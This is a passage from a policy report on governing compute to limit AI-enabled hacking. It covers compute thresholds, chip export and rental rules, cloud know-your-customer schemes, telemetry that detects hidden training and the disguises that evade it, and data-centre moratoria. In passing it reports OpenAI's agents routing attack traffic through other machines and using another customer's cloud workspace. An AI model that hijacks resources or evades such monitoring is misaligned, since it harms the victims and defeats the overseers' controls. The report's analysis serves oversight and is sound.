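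Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student with 20 billion active parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, one-seventeenth of the EU threshold. Training an existing model of that size on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's hacking transcripts would take only 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The student would not gain all of the teacher's abilities, but it might gain enough for a narrow job such as turning patches into exploits. Ansari adds that developers can now compress abilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware.

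An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The final text has no such clause and doesn't mention the compute a developer uses to generate a teacher model's outputs. In both New York and California, a company is a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations itself, so somebody who fine-tunes another company's open-weight model for hacking with little compute would apparently take on no duties.

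The third objection is that algorithms become more efficient, so each year a developer needs less compute to reach the same ability. If the compute needed for a given level of hacking skill halved every year, a skill that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over three years. To keep covering that skill, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold.

But frontier developers also keep using more compute. If the compute in their largest training runs doubles every six months, as it did on average over the thirteen years that Sastry and colleagues studied, a threshold set at the level of the largest run will be a tenth of that level in about 20 months. The rule then covers more and more models, including many that are no longer remarkable. Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari reports, want the EU to raise its threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and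 review it periodically. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the figure but gives no formula for doing so.

A regulator that wants to monitor only the few most advanced models should therefore raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one that wants to monitor every model capable of a certain kind of attack should lower it as algorithms improve. The FRONTIER Act confuses these aims. It requires a review every two years that takes algorithmic efficiency into account, but lets officials only raise the threshold, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it when the concern is hacking.

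Ansari concludes that "training compute determines capability" is now false at the frontier, which is fair if it means that compute alone does not determine what a model can do. But distillation needs a capable teacher model, and fine-tuning and scaffolding need a model to start from. Those models were often trained with a great deal of compute, and a threshold may well have covered their developers even if it does not cover the person who adapted the model.

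### Using a threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these objections. They reply that a threshold only has to pick out which models should be tested. Ansari agrees, calling thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that cannot work as a regime on its own. Erben and colleagues, whose defence is the most technical that Ansari describes, concede that enforcement at the inference stage remains an open problem.

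The best argument for this use of thresholds is their low cost. A developer can check in a minute whether a model crosses the threshold, and most companies will find that theirs are nowhere near it. Belfield expected only a few companies to do frontier training runs, once or twice a year each, and thought compliance would cost them little compared with the training itself. Running a serious hacking evaluation on every new model would cost far more, and too few people are qualified to do it.

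A first filter should catch too many models rather than too few, because an unnecessary test takes a developer some time and money, while a missed model could do much more damage. The EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is therefore the better one for hacking. The example model at 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> would get a closer look under the EU rule and none under the American state laws. However, the EU threshold also gives a longer list of models to an AI Office that may already have too few staff.

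A filter's value also depends on the test that follows it. In the EU, the Commission can obtain the model and evaluate it. California lets the developer choose the danger levels, run the assessments and publish a summary, so a model can cross 10<sup>26</sup> there without anyone independent testing how well it hacks. The FRONTIER Act would send licensed outside organisations to assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

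A rule needs other criteria to cover models trained with less compute than its threshold. A regulator could test any model that scores well on a public hacking benchmark, or any model distilled from one that the rule already covers. This would cover a company about to publish the weights of a small but capable model, though it would not stop a criminal from fine-tuning a model in private.

Testers also have to decide how much inference compute to allow, since a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one. They should give it at least as much as a well-funded attacker could afford, along with the usual tools, and test again when the developer changes either. The FRONTIER Act similarly calls for a new risk assessment when warranted by a significant change in deployment, such as adding a feature, allowing customers to fine-tune the model or releasing its weights. This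 applies only to models already above 10<sup>26</sup>.

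## Restricting who can buy or rent AI chips abroad

A government can enforce a compute threshold only against developers it can fine or sue. To influence developers in China, the United States instead restricts their access to chips by requiring licences from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the most capable chips could still rent them in a third country.

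### How an export licence works

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length keeps the score about the same whichever format the maker advertises. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800. They start at 1,600 for chips with high performance per square millimetre, since a maker could otherwise avoid the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

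The company sending the chips applies for the licence. It may be an American exporter, or a foreign company that sends the chips on to another country (a re-export) or hands them to a new user in the same country (an in-country transfer). The US also claims authority over AI chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre can need an American licence.

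Applicants have to give the total TPP of each item they want to ship, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile, and BIS encourages them to show how they calculated it. BIS then consults other departments. For some destinations it starts from a presumption of denial, so the applicant has to show why the sale should be an exception. For others it decides case by case, weighing the buyer, the intended use and the risk that the chips will end up with someone else.

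The seller must first work out whether it needs a licence. Many of the rules depend on what the seller knows about the buyer. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and a seller cannot avoid it by ignoring warning signs, such as a new company ordering thousands of chips when it has no data centre to put them in.

Whether a buyer needs a licence also depends on where its parent company is based. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence just as its parent would. BIS says this requirement has applied since November 2023, but Asia Times described the guidance as closing a year-old loophole through which Chinese technology companies had bought banned Nvidia chips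 for their units in Singapore and Malaysia.

The confusion probably goes back to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster note that this left companies unsure about older guidance that the rule had written into the regulations. BIS let legitimate data centre operators keep the chips they had and use them until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

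In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The headquarters test still restricts many of these affiliates' access to AI chips, but only where the parent company is in China or another restricted country.

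### Looser sales to China, then a dropped draft

American policy on AI chips did not move steadily in one direction in 2026. On 15 January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) switched to case-by-case review of sales to China and Macau for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

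The conditions in the Federal Register are meant to give American buyers priority. The seller has to show that the exports will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity from chips intended for them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the US. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers to avoid giving banned parties remote access to the chips.

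The 50% cap still allows a great deal of compute. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American users, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. If someone could make all 500,000 work together, each at 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, they would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under six days. BIS could refuse such an application, so actual exports could be lower than the cap allows.

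In March, a draft rule leaked that would have required licences for AI chip exports to nearly every country, with tougher conditions for larger orders. The administration dropped it the same month. The rule BIS issued in November is narrower, but its restrictions on renting chips may go further than the draft's critics expected.

### What the November rule restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers both chip sales and rentals, although press accounts differ on this. It regulates rentals by controlling the chips used to provide them. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips if the sender knows that they are going to a data centre that will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with a head office, or an ultimate parent's head office, in Macau or a country under a US arms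 embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

Under this part of the rule, the licence depends on who a data centre's customers are, so the data centre itself can be in Japan or France, for example. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) wrongly describes this part as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries.

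BIS took this indirect route because it had held that renting out computing power is not an export. It reached that view in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The firm reads the new rule as narrowing the old position without overturning it. A Chinese company that rents chips in Texas therefore seems to fall outside the rule, since the chips never leave the United States.

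"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Dividing by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, or about 330 B200s. Suppose a customer rents 760 H100s and trains on them at 40% of their peak speed:

760 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second.

That comes to about 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, just short of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. Reaching the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take more than ten years, while a cluster of 20,000 such chips would reach it in under five months. 12 million TPP is therefore a fairly strict limit on training frontier models.

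BIS adds up the compute of linked data centres, meaning those networked to share resources and balance their workloads, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across them. A customer could perhaps still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. That arrangement would work poorly for training a large model but well for running many copies of a finished one.

The control also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence for the new use. The control also covers foreign servers that contain the American chips. Most US export rules exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but this one has no such minimum.

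BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption may be hard to police, because a company that rents out bare servers often cannot see what a customer runs on them.

Data centres that were renting above the limit to these customers before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". CyberScoop reports that the 90 days apply to companies with pending chip sales, but those companies have a separate 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way.

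The second part of the rule requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers chips sent to those countries more likely than normal to be diverted elsewhere. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor could not.

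The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system for governments that tolerate evasion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and whether BIS can enforce these measures.

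The following invented cases show how the two parts fit together.

| Transaction | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Japanese company buys chips to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| The same company rents 500 H100s to that developer and has no other customers from embargoed countries | No |
| It rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No, under the exemption |
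| A Malaysian company buys chips for Malaysian customers | Yes |
| An American company ships chips to its own data centre in Malaysia for local customers | No, but the exporter has to report |
| A data centre in Texas rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Apparently not |

To comply, exporters, data centres and chip factories have to investigate their customers and anyone who indirectly owns or controls them. This can mean tracing a chain from a server maker through a data centre and a reseller to the company that uses the chips. Factories must also presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless its designer can show otherwise, and designers tied to restricted countries have fewer ways to do so. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to get its AI chips made at a foreign factory by describing them as something else.

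BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights, which the administration had never enforced. That category would have addressed hacking more directly than most chip controls, because an attacker can do damage with a stolen model using very few chips.

BIS normally writes its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier. The scandal may have sped up the rule but is very unlikely to have prompted it, since the rule runs to 132 pages and Wiley Rein described it as long-awaited. Hacking was a minor motive at most. BIS listed "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption"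 among the dangers of advanced AI, after weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons.

The rule took effect without prior public comment because it was issued as an interim final rule. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the main subjects to include the 12 million limit and how BIS adds up linked sites.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company two years earlier, and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped China get around the export controls. CyberScoop cites reports that Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

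The case became a scandal in November 2026 after reports of a relationship between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang. American policymakers are looking into whether she is a Chinese government asset, which Jensen Huang disputes. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. On 3 December, he told a Senate hearing that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In 2025, Nvidia had said its visits to Megaspeed's sites found no sign of diverted chips.

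Jensen Huang says Nvidia complied with the export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records that might show whether officials mishandled the investigation.

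Nobody has yet shown publicly that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and whether it broke the law depends on what it did. Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence would have been illegal throughout. Buying them for a data centre in Malaysia would have needed a licence if Megaspeed's real parent was Chinese. If Megaspeed was independent and only rented the chips to Chinese customers, BIS's position since 2009 suggests that the rentals were lawful, at least until November 2026. BIS now takes a stricter view of some earlier rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls its claims about the legal status of those rentals contestable.

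The case also suggests how good inspections have to be. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including the server around it, $12 billion buys 300,000 chips. If 1% went missing, that would be 3,000 chips, about four times as many as the new rule lets a Chinese company rent without a licence. An inspector who walks through a data centre and sees full racks could easily miss that loss, but location checks built into the chips might catch it.

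### Estimates of smuggling and renting

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank). The range is too wide to be much help in judging whether enforcement is improving, and the estimate predates both the looser January policy and the tighter November one.

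Court cases provide more certain evidence but cover far fewer chips. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, or about 4% of the median estimate for 2024.

There is no official estimate, even a rough one, of the amount of rented compute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not quantify the computing involved when it announced the November rule. Data centres that apply for licences will have to describe their customers, which may soon give BIS a baseline, but only for operators that choose to apply.

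Prices might be a better guide to whether the controls work. If restricted chips are scarce in China, they should cost much more there than elsewhere, and the gap should widen when enforcement improves. A small gap would suggest that smugglers are meeting demand or that buyers have found alternatives. The same comparison works for rental prices at data centres that accept Chinese customers and at those that do not.

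The Remote Access Security Act would deal with renting more directly by giving the Commerce Department explicit power to control network access to restricted chips, wherever the chips are. BIS would no longer have to wait for someone to export or transfer a chip. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The November rule does some of this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But a later administration can withdraw a rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law, and only the bill would clearly cover the data centre in Texas.

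### Whether this would prevent hacking

The best argument for export controls as a defence against hacking is that they slow the training of new models in China. A Chinese developer that cannot assemble tens of thousands of good chips will finish its next frontier model later, or make a weaker one, and Chinese state hackers will have to wait for it too. Chinese companies also publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Delaying those would keep them from criminals everywhere for longer, and give defenders more time to find and patch flaws with the better models they already have.

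Some evidence suggests that the shortage hurts Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. It is much less clear how long a delay the controls have caused. The US blacklisted the AI developer Zhipu in January 2025, but Zhipu later published GLM-5.2. Hugging Face used that model to analyse the July break-in, and an attacker could have downloaded it just as easily.

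None of these restrictions would have stopped the hacking that happened in 2026. Neither OpenAI's agents nor the thieves with stolen accounts needed an exported chip. The attacker behind exploit_agent may be in Russia, which is under a US arms embargo, but its local models could have run on a single server. The rental limit allows 95 servers with eight H100s each, enough for 16 to 130 attacks a day at the earlier estimate of 140 to 1,100 chip-hours per attack.

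State hackers can also use American models instead of Chinese ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the work. The hackers reached the model through accounts, while the chips it ran on stayed with the provider. If export controls hold Chinese models back, such groups will have more reason to use American ones.

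The main objection to the controls is that they push buyers towards Chinese chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Nvidia has money at stake, but the argument deserves an answer. Every order that goes to Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, pays for better chips and attracts programmers to its software. If Huawei then sells to data centres in Malaysia or Brazil, those data centres won't need an American licence or have to check their customers for BIS. The US would then have less influence over AI there than if American companies had sold the chips.

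Supporters of the controls reply that the limited output of Chinese factories, not a lack of customers, restricts how many chips Huawei can sell. China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and export controls have largely cut it off from foreign high-bandwidth memory. The Chinese government also promotes domestic chips regardless of US policy. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Loosening the controls might therefore win back fewer customers than Nvidia hopes.

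Supporters of the restrictions have the better case on training, at least for now, though the evidence is thinner than either side suggests. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while using Huawei chips to run models. By January 2026, Zhipu said it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware. Hackers only need to run a model to break into a server, and Chinese chips are a more convincing substitute for running models than for training them.

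The risk of losing buyers is probably greatest in the five newly restricted countries, where many companies have no connection to China and would prefer Nvidia chips. A Malaysian operator would probably wait three weeks for a licence, but might buy from Huawei if it heard nothing for a year. BIS can reduce that risk by deciding quickly on applicants who pass its checks, but this would take more licensing officers, which it may not be able to spare given the doubts about its enforcement capacity.

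## Monitoring cloud customers and limiting data-centre construction

The November export rule makes chip sellers find out who will rent the chips they send abroad. A know-your-customer rule would give a similar duty to cloud companies, including American ones with American customers. Such a rule would affect who can use data centres. People often confuse it with limits on how many can be built, which became a big election issue in 2026.

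### How a know-your-customer scheme works

Banks must verify their customers' identities, watch for suspicious transactions and report them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute.

Their scheme has a size trigger, so that cloud companies don't have to investigate every small customer. They suggested starting at about the total FLOP used to train GPT-4. A cloud company can estimate whether an order might reach that level from chip-hours, which it already records for billing. Suppose a start-up wants 10,000 chips for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), and each chip manages 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second:

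10,000 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

That is more than Belfield's figure of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4, so the start-up has to pass the checks before it gets the chips. A customer that starts small and keeps adding chips would have to pass the checks as it approached the trigger.

The start-up gives the cloud company proof of incorporation, a list of directors and a general description of how it plans to use the compute. It also provides the names, home addresses and identity numbers of its beneficial owners, the people who own at least 25% of it or have substantial control over it. The cloud company checks these details against official registries and sanctions lists.

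The checks continue during the rental. If a customer said it would run a finished model but its chips seem to be training a new one, the cloud company investigates. It also reports customers who fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government, such as those whose source of money is unclear. The government can then have the cloud company refuse or suspend service. Egan and Heim consider this an advantage over export controls, since a cloud company can end a rental at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip.

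American regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large cash transactions for more than a decade after 1972, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers then split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide its work among several cloud companies. To detect this, the companies would have to share information about their customers, which US antitrust law may restrict. As with the export rule's limit on rented chips, splitting the work hinders training much more than hacking.

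### What a cloud company can learn from outside

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for cloud companies. They would protect models from theft, keep records, check what developers report about their training runs and cut off those who break the rules. The table summarises what cloud companies can learn about a computing job, according to the paper.

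| Information | What it can reveal | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, network address | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job is probably training or inference | Partly, usually by working more slowly |
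| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | Partly, usually by working more slowly |
| Code, data and prompts | What the job is for | Cloud companies normally cannot inspect these |

A frontier training run is recognisable because it keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, and those chips regularly exchange data with each other but send little to or from the internet. Six cloud companies told Heim and colleagues that providers often already collect data on chip use and network traffic to improve their services.

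Smaller jobs are harder to recognise, especially if the customer disguises them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested software that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Across more than 1,400 runs on nine kinds of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They also disguised training in 20 ways, for instance by slowing the chip or mixing in inference. Without earlier examples of a disguise, the software detected at least 90% of the training for 15 of the 20, but only about 43% for the hardest.

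Someone who controls the machine could also falsify those readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Disguising training cut its speed by 28% to 69%.

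Of the disguises tested, the hardest to detect mixed inference with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing because it trains only a small set of added weights. The detector caught 48% to 88% of these jobs when it had no earlier examples of the disguise, and at least 98% with an extra rule that looked for a brief dip in power. This is probably the most relevant result for hacking, because somebody adapting an open-weight model for break-ins might well use low-rank adaptation. But the tests used one chip in a laboratory, and the results may not carry over to a commercial data centre.

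False alarms are another problem. Rahman and Tajdari's software mistook about 3% of non-training jobs for training, so a cloud company that ran it on 10,000 such jobs would get about 300 false alarms. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if mistakes led to reports to a regulator. A cloud company should therefore first check how many chips each job uses, and classify only the larger jobs.

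Even perfect software of this kind would label a hacking agent only as inference. Network traffic can reveal more, such as a rented server scanning thousands of addresses, but an attacker can route that traffic through other machines, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### The law in the US and the EU

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies' foreign customers. The rule drew on executive orders 13984 and 14110 (official text at Justia, 2024). Its main provisions would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report foreigners who trained large AI models with potential uses in hacking, and would let Commerce restrict access for certain people or countries (National Law Review).

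The rule's definition of a large AI model, quoted by Ankura, covers models that could "aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity", including the discovery of software flaws. However, the rule would have required reports on training such a model, not on using one.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI reporting duty, is no longer in force. American cloud companies therefore seem to have no general duty to verify who rents their chips, although the November export rule requires some checks for data centres abroad.

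The EU's AI Act does not appear to require cloud companies to identify the people who rent their chips. Heim and colleagues note that a separate EU rule requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. Those reports would not help an investigator find a customer.

Companies that sell access to models already do some monitoring voluntarily. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud division all identify account holders, though without a full identity check, and can trace requests. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google keeps its logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. If investigators learn of an attack three months later, the most useful evidence may be gone. Requiring providers to keep logs for longer could help, though it would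 reduce privacy somewhat.

### Two tests of the scheme

Suppose an attacker rents one server with eight chips, installs an open-weight model and spends six days breaking into a company. This costs about $3,300, using the earlier estimate of 1,100 chip-hours. Running at 40% of peak speed, the server would need almost 200 years to do enough computation to trigger Egan and Heim's checks, so the attacker would never face them. Egan and Heim acknowledged that their scheme would miss smaller models that help with malicious hacking, and left those to other safeguards.

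Lowering the trigger enough to cover such attacks would defeat its purpose, because the cheapest version of the illustrative attack cost about $420 in rent, and many students and small businesses spend more. The 2024 proposal instead required a basic identity check for every foreign customer, whatever the size of the order. This could be combined with a thorough check for very large orders.

A basic check would probably stop careless attackers, but a determined one can use false documents, hire somebody to open the account or rent from a company in a country without the rule. The check should also stop an AI agent from renting chips in its own name, a possibility Egan and Heim mentioned in 2023. But in July OpenAI's agents used another customer's workspace at Modal, so they didn't need to rent anything.

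The records may be more useful than the check, if investigators can trace the attack past the server that relayed its commands. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, called the 2024 proposal's definition of cloud services "expansive" because it included proxy services, which pass on other people's traffic. That breadth helps in tracing an attack, because investigators could start with the relay's customer records and work back towards the chips.

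A cloud company can suspend an attacker's account once it has been identified. Heim and colleagues rated this as highly feasible, since providers do it routinely. They thought providers could not yet block a particular model on every account, because that would require looking inside customers' computing jobs. An attacker who has kept a copy of the model could probably resume on another company's chips the same day.

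The identity check is even less effective against a stolen account, because the registered owner is genuine. Continued monitoring is more likely to work. In one of the thefts described earlier, the intruder asked the cloud company for a larger GPU allowance. The company could have phoned a contact named when the account was opened and asked whether the request was genuine. The call would have taken a few minutes and would not have required reading any of the customer's data.

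Suspending a stolen account can also hurt the victim. For example, a bank may run its payment systems on the same account that a thief is using to rent chips. The cloud company should therefore start by blocking the stolen key and shutting down only the machines the thief rented. Heim and colleagues likewise suggest milder measures than suspension, such as stopping one job or reducing a customer's compute.

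After an incident, a regulator could judge the scheme by how quickly the cloud company cut off the attacker and whether its records led to a real person. The number of suspicious-customer reports would be a poor measure, because companies can raise it by reporting more innocent people.

### The privacy objection

Cloud customers store medical records, trade secrets and unreleased products on rented machines. Some providers sell confidential computing, which uses hardware to stop even the provider from reading a customer's data. If the law required providers to inspect what customers run, they might have to stop selling confidential computing, and customers with sensitive data might switch to providers in another country.

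This objection is weak against the original scheme, which would use billing records and identity documents from a few very large customers. Those customers already give their banks much of the same information. The objection is stronger against identity checks on every small customer, since each cloud company would then hold a large collection of identity documents for hackers to steal. Judging by banking, a wide scheme could also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

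Reading the contents of a job would intrude most on privacy, but a company would usually have to do it to recognise an attack early. Providers of commercial models already check many requests for abuse, so making them look for hacking would add less intrusion than letting every chip rental company read its customers' data. An attacker could also avoid inspection on rented chips by buying a server. Inspecting content is therefore much easier to justify for commercial models than for rented hardware, where basic identity records and fast suspension seem enough.

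### Warner's bill on large data centres

Senator Warner's other AI bill, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054), would apply to data centres with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not they run AI. King & Spalding explain that operators would have to report their electricity and water use, backup power and distance from neighbouring property. New sites would report estimates at least 180 days before opening, and existing ones would report every year. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the figures.

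Under the bill, careless failures to report could bring fines of up to $50,000 a day, and deliberate ones up to $100,000. The bill doesn't specify which federal agency would collect the fines if a state chose not to enforce the rules. It would also override confidentiality agreements that prevent disclosure.

The tax part applies only to AI data centres, defined as sites that have at least one GPU and use at least 20% of the facility for AI. The bill includes no method for calculating that 20%. Owners would lose bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct much of the cost of equipment in its first year, but they could still deduct the cost over a longer period. Sites that earned a gold or platinum rating under the LEED green-building standard, or met an equivalent standard, would be exempt. King & Spalding gave S.5054 the same poor odds this session as Warner's bill on frontier models.

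S.5054 could help compute governance a little, although that isn't its purpose. A 25-megawatt site can power almost 20,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling, so a public list of such sites would make it easier to find the machines that could train frontier models. The list would not identify the chips inside or the customers using them.

### Moratoria and the November votes

New York went further on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide moratorium on very large data centres. The order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year while officials write new rules, according to the governor's announcement on WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. Hochul also wants to repeal the sales tax exemptions for these sites. King (2026) reported in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*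 that her stated concerns were utility bills, water supplies and noise. New York deals with dangerous models separately, through the RAISE Act.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*; Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, while five other Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for developments costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

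Not all 40 results were legally binding, since some of the measures in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory. The results are also a poor guide to national opinion, because towns already fighting over a data centre are more likely to hold such a vote. In Ohio, opposition does seem to extend beyond those towns, since 71% of respondents in an October poll by Bowling Green State University supported a temporary ban on new construction.

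Most of the reported motives for opposing data centres are unrelated to hacking. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. In Texas, where Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium, the cost of tax breaks was another issue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of the state's sales tax exemption is approaching $3.3 billion.

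Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that voters also wanted a pause on AI development itself. Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for such a pause, cites polls that found support for one. Many voters may well have wanted a pause, but the local measures were about buildings, so the results cannot show whether they did.

### Why a building limit does little against hacking

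A moratorium on construction leaves existing data centres and their chips running, and it doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded. The illustrative attack needs only one server, and a data centre just under the 25-megawatt limit in those four Ohio cities could hold about 2,000 such servers, even allowing for cooling. Owners may also be able to replace old chips with faster ones in the same building, so computing power can grow without new construction.

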